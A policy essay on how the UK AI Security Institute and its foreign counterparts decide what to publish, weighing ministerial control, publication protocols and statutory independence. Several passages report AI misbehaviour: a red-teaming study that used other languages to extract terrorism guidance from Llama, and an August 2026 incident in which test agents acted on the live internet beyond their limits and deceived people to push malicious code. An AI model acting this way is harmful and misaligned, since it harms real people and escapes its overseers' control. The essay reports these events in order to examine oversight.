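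Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT and later the minister for AI, has since told MPs that AISI has tested more than 30 models, but has not given them a list (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" because of "commercial and security sensitivities", but that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

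Two MPs also got no details when they asked about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January, one asked whether AISI had assessed it for harms before launch. Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, said only that the institute regularly tested models from leading laboratories. In February, another MP asked what information the department held on any such assessment, and Narayan repeated the "running commentary" answer.

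There is a case for refusing every time. If ministers confirmed which tests had taken place, their silence about any other model would reveal that its developer had said no, and the company might resent that enough to leave the arrangement. But the committee wanted to know whether developers are refusing, and MPs can't judge a voluntary system without that information. The kind of information ministers had been declining to give Parliament also sometimes comes out in the press. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI a pre-release version of Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

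An MP who gets an unhelpful answer can't appeal to the Information Commissioner, but can send the same question as an FOI request. The department would then have to cite an exemption to withhold the information and, for most exemptions, weigh the public interest.

Select committees have more leverage because they can question officials in person and publish their letters. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI. The request "went unconfirmed" for almost two months, and AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs are away. In a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) complained that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament, and copied the letter to the minister.

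De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October, the same afternoon as executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee asked the companies how they worked with AISI, so it could compare their answers with the institute's. But it couldn't expect de Zoete to speak as freely as an outside scientist, because government guidance says civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, and de Zoete appeared alongside the Cabinet Office's most senior official.

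Some of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed in its November report concern disclosure, including gaps in evidence of safety before a model's release, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. New duties on companies in the first two areas could give the public information that AISI now receives only if companies volunteer it.

Ministers can also volunteer information. The minister told MPs about several incidents, including AISI's own, in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, in a written statement of 7 September (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Three days earlier, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, had asked what rules required anyone to report such incidents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had already reported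 the incidents, so the statement was more useful as an official account than as a disclosure.

The letter on AI risk from AISI's directors to the Prime Minister was released the fastest. According to the transcript posted by Byrne, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the letter had arrived the day before, read parts of it aloud and promised to publish it that afternoon. If he had kept it private, section 35 would probably have applied, and anyone who requested it might not have received a refusal until after Christmas.

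## How do other countries' institutes decide what to publish?

American government scientists seem to have firmer rules protecting their publications than AISI's staff do, but the White House has interfered with their work more openly. In June 2026 it reportedly told CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

### NIST's approval rules

CAISI belongs to NIST, where publishing is a large part of the job. NIST scientists normally need approval from technical colleagues, their managers and an editorial review board before they publish a paper. A 2008 order on public communications from the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, leaves approval of research papers to the head of the agency or a delegate, who cannot reject a paper because of what its findings imply for policy. AISI's technical papers don't seem to have an equivalent protection.

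The order's protections don't cover classified or proprietary information, and it treats documents that discuss both policy and research differently from those that discuss only research. An official who wanted to hold back a report on whether American businesses should trust a Chinese model could fairly easily describe it as policy. It is also unclear how closely the current administration follows the order.

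When NIST writes guidance, it usually publishes a draft, invites comments and then revises it. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the help an AI model gives someone beyond what they could manage alone. Anyone in the United States can reprint a published NIST report, because American law gives no domestic copyright in what federal employees write as part of their job.

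When CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that CAISI would stay within NIST. CAISI's duties include looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". AISI's stated mission includes nothing like the second duty.

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, so it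 would probably publish less than AISI even if nobody interfered.

### A red-teaming study that stayed private

The best-known unpublished American study predates CAISI. In October 2024, several dozen researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, spent two days red-teaming AI systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The systems included Meta's language model Llama and Synthesia's video avatar generator. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. Some used languages such as Russian and Telugu to get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups.

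The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance. Participants used its list of generative AI risks to classify what went wrong, and found some of the categories too vague to help much. This was arguably the most useful result, because companies were already using the guidance.

Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had finished a report on the exercise but never published it. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told Wired that NIST withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

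The evidence for a political motive comes from unnamed people, and no public document confirms it. If they are right, officials guessed what the incoming administration would dislike and acted without being told to. Such caution is harder to prove than a minister's refusal, because it may leave no written record.

The guess may have been partly wrong. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the new administration called for this sort of red-teaming, but it also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's risk framework. A report that treated misinformation as a failure of AI systems could well have annoyed the administration, even if red-teaming itself did not.

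NIST did publish a report on a separate trial that included red-teaming. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes how five organisations submitted seven AI applications for testing in three scenarios, including meal planning and avoiding television spoilers. The report may have been easier to publish because these subjects are much safer than terrorism.

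### What CAISI publishes about Chinese models

CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official. The reports appear to cover DeepSeek's earlier models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They include American models mainly for comparison, although CAISI's predecessor published two reports on American models with AISI in 2024.

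In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. To measure how far the models repeated Chinese government positions, CAISI asked each one a set of politically sensitive questions and calculated the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. It used a larger set of questions for its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST warns readers not to compare the new scores with the old ones.

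These reports suit a government that wants businesses to buy American, but CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. NIST's summary adds that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI has tested, although people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

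The AI Security Institute (AISI) separately reached a similar conclusion, finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Two governments with different interests got roughly the same answer, which is a good reason to trust CAISI's measurements even if politics affects which models it writes about.

Politics, or at least indecision, has also affected when the reports come out. The former State Department official recalls that CAISI's staff tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The official wants more testing of Chinese models and so has a reason to stress the delay, but was in government at the time.

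### The pause in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave part of the government's model testing to security agencies. It required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

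Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public learns.

The pause followed two other interventions. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

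Politicians from both parties objected. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. A few days earlier, the House science committee had advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

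The pause was either short or incomplete. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later. Both models are Chinese. The administration may have made an exception for them, or it may have lifted the pause and then reimposed it.

CAISI doesn't seem to have published a report on a named model since. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. In its action plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate", so officials could stop publishing them without technically breaking the instruction.

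The centre has continued to release guidance that doesn't rate anyone's product, including the draft on uplift and a list of practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore a little too broad.

Some of the centre's work now reaches the public through a company. On 28 October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with the centre under a research agreement, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the test data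 private.

Publishing through a partner company may be easier than publishing a government report, since the company takes responsibility for the results. But it also lets a company that sells testing services decide how to present them.

Outsiders have had little success getting more information. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under US freedom of information law for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026. But the White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

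### Kimi K3: one result from two governments

In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, two governments used the same measurements for different purposes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, so American officials can approve a report within a week when they want to.

They ran two main tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network with 32 steps. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber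 Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Shown only in a chart |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Shown only in a chart | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is too large to be luck. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is less certain, because it is only eight percentage points on 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 also led on the second test. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%.

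The assessment also places the models on a single scale of hacking ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have taken different tests. In the simplest version, a model has an ability a, a task has a difficulty d, and the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A model succeeds half the time at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability rises by 400 points, its odds of success increase tenfold, which raises its chance from 50% to about 91%. A 200-point rise would take it to about 76%. The scale is useful because it can combine many benchmarks, but Kimi K3's position on it came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes acknowledge this and give the model a wider margin of error.

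They also disclose that they tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore measures ability, and a criminal might find the weaker Chinese model more useful.

On its website, NIST begins with America's advantage, and in the first finding it describes Kimi K3 three times as "significantly below" the most recent leading models. Much further down, it states that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone has directed it to and given it access, which companies with such systems would probably want to read first.

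AISI's one-line summary is similar but drier: Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". The two governments differed more clearly in how they presented the joint text. The chart of American and Chinese progress over time is credited only to CAISI, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also notes. This fits CAISI's duty to assess international competition in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the report to CAISI in a social media post and used it to argue that the United States still leads.

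The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more interested in the gap between open and closed models, wherever they come from. In its July analysis, it measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and it planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the model's weights were public. Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download today's best hacking abilities. AISI had found that the lag was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and had since been shrinking.

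Khanna quoted the finding about safeguards as evidence that Chinese models were dangerous and that CAISI needed a permanent director. Within three weeks, people in Washington had used the same short report both to boast and to warn. The institutes had called it "preliminary". NIST updated its page on 12 August without listing what had changed.

### Institutes that mostly publish guidance and tools

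Elsewhere, institutes have published less about how good or dangerous particular products are. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University, where academics are used to publishing. Project Moonshot, the country's best-known testing software, helps developers run benchmarks and red-teaming on language models. It comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a separate body set up by the government, which releases the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. This is nearly as permissive as the MIT licence that AISI chose for Inspect. The main differences are that people who pass on changed files must mark them as changed, and that contributors explicitly allow others to use any patents covering their code.

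Japan's institute, Japan AISI, operates within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency. One of its reports, available in English, advises organisations on what to do when an AI system goes wrong. It assumes that "incidents are inevitable" and argues that standard advice on computer incidents, including NIST's, doesn't deal well with systems whose reasons nobody can observe. An organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may have to shut everything down. The report therefore proposes judging AI systems partly on whether operators can see what the systems are doing and contain them.

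A document like this is easier to publish than a test result because it contains no criticism of companies, no dangerous techniques and nothing a minister would find awkward to explain.

South Korea's institute is part of a state-funded electronics research organisation, and Canada's belongs to the federal industry department, which pays academics to do much of the research. Grant-funded academics can presumably publish more freely than officials.

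The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. As a regulator, it can demand more information than AISI can, but it may be able to publish less of it, because the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information and trade secrets obtained through enforcement. If the office tested a model and found a serious problem, the result might become evidence in a case against the developer, and officials would have good reason to keep it private until the case ended. The office's best-known publication is therefore a rulebook, the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025.

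In July 2024, less than three months after the launch of Inspect, NIST released Dioptra, a free, open tool for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

### How the international network agrees on a text

The United States, Britain and eight other governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 under a different name. The name may have changed because the United States prefers to avoid the word "safety", which AISI and CAISI had already dropped from their own names.

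The network's members have run three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a small trial. In the second, early in 2025, they tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, then had both people and a language model mark the replies. They wanted to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether an automated marker could be trusted in those languages.

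The third exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cybersecurity. The participants used public benchmarks, so they didn't have to share secret questions. They focused on problems with the tests themselves and said little about which model did best. The United States took part in the first exercise but not in the second or third.

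A joint report is much easier to approve when it avoids rankings. France has a leading AI company, Mistral, and every other member has companies or allies it doesn't want to offend. But all of them can agree that a tester should read an agent's transcript as well as its score.

The network doesn't seem to have published rules for how members approve a common text, but the format of its recent work suggests how they handle disagreement. In February 2026 it published a list of key practices for evaluations and a list of open questions, and members continued this work in Seoul in July. With two lists, members can put the practices they all accept in the first and move disagreements to the second, so one reluctant government doesn't have to block the whole document. The drawback is that the agreed list will tend to contain only what the most cautious member accepts.

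The former State Department official has proposed going further, with close partners regularly publishing joint assessments of named models. China would find it harder to dismiss these as American protectionism. The Kimi K3 report suggests that two governments can produce a joint assessment quickly when the developer comes from neither country. An unfavourable joint report on an American model would be harder to produce, and is unlikely for now because the White House controls what CAISI publishes.

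The table compares the three countries whose tools and arrangements are easiest to set side by side.

| Country | Institute's parent body | Who approves publication | Results on named models | Open tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cabinet Office since July 2026; DSIT before that | The department, and the minister for media contact | Detailed and frequent in 2026 | Inspect (MIT licence) and several extensions |
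| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST for research papers; the White House has reportedly stopped model reports | Five reports on Chinese models; two on American models, both with AISI | Dioptra |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | Unclear outside joint exercises | Project Moonshot (Apache 2.0 licence), from a separate foundation |

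## Should ministers control what the institute publishes?

Two events in the second half of 2026 tested how candid AISI can be when ministers have authority over what it releases. In August, it had to explain a serious failure in its own testing. In November, its directors warned the Prime Minister that current methods of controlling AI might not be good enough. The public learned of both quickly, but for different reasons.

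### The August incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its research systems. They traced it to a routine evaluation of hacking ability, in which seven models attempted a challenge on simulated networks. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

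| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 to 28 July | Agents act outside the limits of the test |
| 28 July | Staff discover this, end the runs within an hour, stop all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models |
| By 6 August | AISI publishes a summary and a technical report |
| 7 September | The AI minister describes the incident to MPs |
| 1 October | AISI reports on its security changes and the work still to do |
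| 23 October | AISI publishes an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved as it did |

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covered the disclosure on 6 August, so AISI went public within nine days of the discovery. AISI didn't say in August when the evaluations it had stopped would restart. But it was testing GPT-6 Astra in simulations before the model's release on 3 September, so the pause can't have halted all its work for long.

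AISI admitted several things that outsiders could not have found out. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as newer ones improved. It had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules.

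It also published enough detail for readers to break down the headline figure of ten bad runs out of 122, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and, judging by the figures, was responsible for nine of the ten bad ones, a rate of about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run out of 35, and the other five models in none. These rates are rough, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind and most of the actions belonged to one long episode.

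AISI's account of the episode is more flattering than the facts. AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and describes the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". But the agents had been active for up to three days before general security monitoring happened to detect them.

AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because GitHub and some of the people the agents had approached knew about it, and part of the activity had taken place in public. The admissions that came with the disclosure are therefore stronger evidence of candour than the decision to disclose. Nothing public shows who cleared the report or whether a minister asked for changes.

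### The November letter

On Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They judged that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Though "highly uncertain", they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The quotations come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

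Burnham told senior MPs on the Monday that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and quoted de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, including the directors' statement of how uncertain they were. No 10 put the letter online at 3.24 that afternoon, and AISI posted it on its blog the same day.

The speed is impressive, but the letter suited the Prime Minister. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham used the hearing to set out principles for an international agreement on AI. A warning from his own experts helped him make the case. His office also disclosed that he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the letter was dated. His office may well have expected the letter or asked for it, though no public document confirms either.

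Publication shows that AISI's directors will put an alarming judgement in writing, and that No 10 didn't insist on a milder one before releasing it. It also shows that clearance takes little time when the Prime Minister wants something published. But it was Burnham who decided to publish, so this was ministerial control used in favour of openness.

The passages Reuters quoted concern technology and companies, and none criticises the government. A letter warning that departments were adopting AI too fast, or that voluntary testing had failed, would be a better test of independence. If the directors had already written such a letter and Burnham had withheld it, the public would have no way of knowing.

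### The case for ministerial control

The government's general position is that ministers decide. The civil service codes reflect it, and Nick Thomas-Symonds defended it in his 2025 letter to the Institute for Government. Nobody seems to have argued in public that a minister should personally approve AISI's papers, so the case for it has to come from more general statements.

The argument for ministerial control starts from accountability. Voters can remove a minister, and MPs can make one answer in public. After the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Davey couldn't have questioned one of AISI's research directors there. When Kyle renamed the institute, he promised to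 keep both Houses of Parliament informed about its work. If ministers have to answer for what AISI publishes, it seems fair to give them some control over it.

Ministers also know things that AISI's scientists may not. A researcher who finds a weakness in a model might be unaware that an intelligence agency is watching a group that wants to exploit it, or that publication would disrupt talks with the United States over access to models. In 2024 AISI itself argued that state-backed evaluators have a "unique capability" to take national security information into account. Arguably, someone who has all this information should decide when to publish.

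Ministers also need to trust the institute's scientists, and may stop inviting them to meetings if they expect every awkward finding to appear in the newspapers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Computer Weekly that through AISI the government was building "scientific capability inside government". AISI has had a kind of access that few independent bodies could hope for. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

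Both 2026 cases somewhat support this position, since ministers had the power to delay publication and evidently didn't use it for long. But they had no strong reason to delay in either case, because the incident was already known outside government and the letter helped the Prime Minister.

The security argument shows that someone with access to secret information should check certain drafts. But a senior official could do that, so the argument doesn't explain why the decision should belong to a minister, who may also care about press coverage.

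Ministers have repeatedly refused to tell MPs which models AISI has tested, which weakens the accountability argument. AISI hasn't always been more forthcoming. The Business and Trade Committee's request for a meeting went unanswered throughout the weeks when AISI discovered, investigated and announced the incident. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". But that conclusion is about risk, and a minister can decide whether a model is too dangerous to allow without also deciding whether the public may read its test scores.

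The move into the Cabinet Office makes ministerial control harder to defend, because the same department now promotes AI in the public sector and employs the scientists most likely to find problems with it. It may also be unclear which minister should be accountable. Dunlop calls the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, an article for the Institute for Government, and points out that the AI minister now works across two departments.

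### The case for a protocol with deadlines

AISI could stay where it is and publish under fixed rules. Sir Stephen Sedley and Sense about Science have pressed for prompt publication of government research in general, and the social research profession already works to a 12-week limit. According to *Large language models and generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a House of Lords committee wanted stronger governance and transparency measures at AISI in 2024 to guard against regulatory capture, meaning undue influence over a public body by the companies it deals with.

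None of them seems to have drafted a protocol for AISI, but the social research protocol is an obvious model. A named official outside the press office would decide what the protocol covers. AISI would have to publish within a set period after finishing a draft, and the period for model tests would need to be well under 12 weeks. Ministers would get notice but no veto. Anyone who wanted to withhold something would have to give a written reason from a short list and set a date for reviewing the decision.

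This would keep the scientists close to ministers and to secret information without anyone having to trust a minister's motives. It could even help ministers. If an American company or the White House complained about a critical report, a minister could truthfully reply that the rules had set its publication date.

The August incident shows that one deadline wouldn't be enough. Under a 12-week limit, AISI could have stayed silent until 20 October, so incidents would need a limit measured in days. Deadlines would have been more useful for the follow-up work. In August AISI was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR, the American evaluator, but it gave no date for publishing the results of either. A delay in publishing those results would attract much less attention than silence about the incident itself, and nobody at GitHub would be able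 to reveal what the audit had found.

A protocol probably shouldn't cover letters to the Prime Minister. If de Zoete and Burnikell knew that every letter would become public, they might write the next one with journalists in mind, or phone instead. But the protocol could require AISI to publish the evidence behind their advice, such as a test showing that a safety technique fails, whether or not the Prime Minister released the letter.

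Enforcement would be the difficult part. The Cabinet Office is already subject to the social research protocol, yet leaves much of its completed research unpublished. The same could happen at AISI if its protocol carried no penalty. A public list of every evaluation AISI completes, with a reason given for each unpublished one, would help more than firmer wording on deadlines, because MPs could then ask about particular gaps. Companies might object that the list revealed which of them had refused access, though AISI could wait until a model's release before listing it.

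### The case for a statutory body

Campaigners have asked for years for AISI to have its own Act of Parliament, but for different purposes. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Its proposal puts the regulator under DSIT, which no longer exists. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses press reports that a planned AI bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body and make companies' voluntary commitments binding.

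*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* describes an earlier proposal that is more relevant to publication. The proposal called for a state AI laboratory led by a technical expert and "free from bureaucratic hindrance", with legislation if necessary. Its model was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder that Parliament created in 2022.

A legal duty to publish would protect AISI from ministers' changes of mind. Ministers changed its name and then its department within 18 months, both times by announcement. They could withdraw a publication protocol just as easily, but removing a legal duty would require a vote in Parliament. The duty would also give staff less reason to guess what a minister might dislike, and make it harder to justify the sort of caution that reportedly kept NIST's red-teaming study private.

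Burnham's plans strengthen the argument, because one of his principles for the G20 is independent verification of AI development. Other governments may question a verifier's independence if it belongs to the Prime Minister's department and he decides when it publishes warnings.

Statutory independence would have made less difference in August. AISI was investigating its own mistake, and a body independent of ministers would have been just as tempted to play it down. A duty to report incidents to somebody else would probably help more. In November, an independent AISI could have published its warning without waiting for the Prime Minister. But the warning might have carried less weight, since Burnham could have ignored a letter from an outside body more easily than one from his own officials.

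If AISI had been a statutory body in July 2026, the government could still have changed the department responsible for it, but its duties and right to publish would have stayed the same.

Under the ControlAI version, AISI would be a regulator and might have to keep more of its findings confidential, as the EU's AI Office may have to. If a separate body did the enforcing, AISI could avoid this and go on measuring and publishing. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

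An Act doesn't guarantee openness either. ARIA isn't subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so an AISI built on that model could disclose less to the public on request than it does now. ARIA's legal status also hasn't settled doubts about its independence from industry. In a letter that the UK Parliament published in September, the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, raised concerns that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role.

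The government hasn't committed itself recently. ControlAI notes that ministers promised to put AISI on a statutory footing in their January 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### How the Office for Budget Responsibility does it

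Britain already has a public body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), that regularly publishes findings ministers don't welcome. It produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. Chancellors used to publish their own forecasts, which critics suspected were too optimistic. The government set up the OBR in 2010, and Parliament gave it a legal basis the following year in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act.

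The Act requires the OBR to report on the public finances and gives it "complete discretion" over how it does so. The OBR must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament, and it has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The Chancellor chooses its chair, but the Treasury Committee of MPs has to agree. In return, the OBR may not examine the effects of policies other than the government's. This keeps it out of party politics and probably makes its freedom easier for ministers to accept.

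Its staff are civil servants, which shows that AISI's scientists could have a legal duty to publish without leaving the civil service.

The OBR has used its freedom to publish information that hurt the government. Two days after the Budget of November 2025, it published a letter to the Treasury Committee listing the forecasts it had given the Treasury in private. These showed that the public finances had looked better than many people had understood from the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves. The letter is much stronger evidence of the OBR's independence than AISI has of its own, because Reeves, the minister responsible, had good reason to want it kept private.

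The OBR's history also shows that such a law can fail if the institute controls the content of its reports but depends on a minister to request them. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, although the OBR had offered to produce one. Parliament mostly fixed this in 2024 by allowing the OBR to report on very large measures without waiting for a request. A law for AISI would need a similar power from the start, since a minister who can't edit a report might decide not to commission it.

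Freedom to publish also left the OBR responsible for its own mistakes. In 2025 people found its forecast online before the Chancellor delivered the Budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. A similar mistake at AISI could release the details of an attack, so an independent institute would need much better security than a forecaster. After the August incident, some MPs might hesitate to give AISI that responsibility.

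### What to put in law

Ministers have a good case for controlling whether the institute's advice is published, but a poor one for controlling its measurements. A Prime Minister needs to be able to receive a frank letter in private. Whether a model completed an attack in ten out of ten attempts is a question of fact, and delaying publication doesn't change the result. Officials with security clearance can remove dangerous details regardless of who the minister is.

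A protocol is the sensible first step because the Cabinet Office could adopt one without a bill. It should cover completed model tests, AISI's own incidents and the reviews that follow them, and include the public list of tests. If the department then ignored its own deadlines, Parliament would have a much stronger reason to write them into law. Judging by the OBR's Act, the law could be short, with a duty to report on certain subjects, control over methods and conclusions, a ban on recommending policies, and MPs' consent to the choice of director.

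Copying the OBR would not guarantee AISI access to models. The OBR's right to information works because the government already holds nearly everything a forecaster needs. AISI needs models that belong to private companies, most of them American, and a company that disliked a guaranteed publication date could refuse to take part. The risk may be smaller than it sounds, since OpenAI still gave AISI its next model after AISI's critical report on GPT-6 Astra. But ministers who wanted to give AISI a firm duty to publish would be wise to include a legal right to test models in the same bill.
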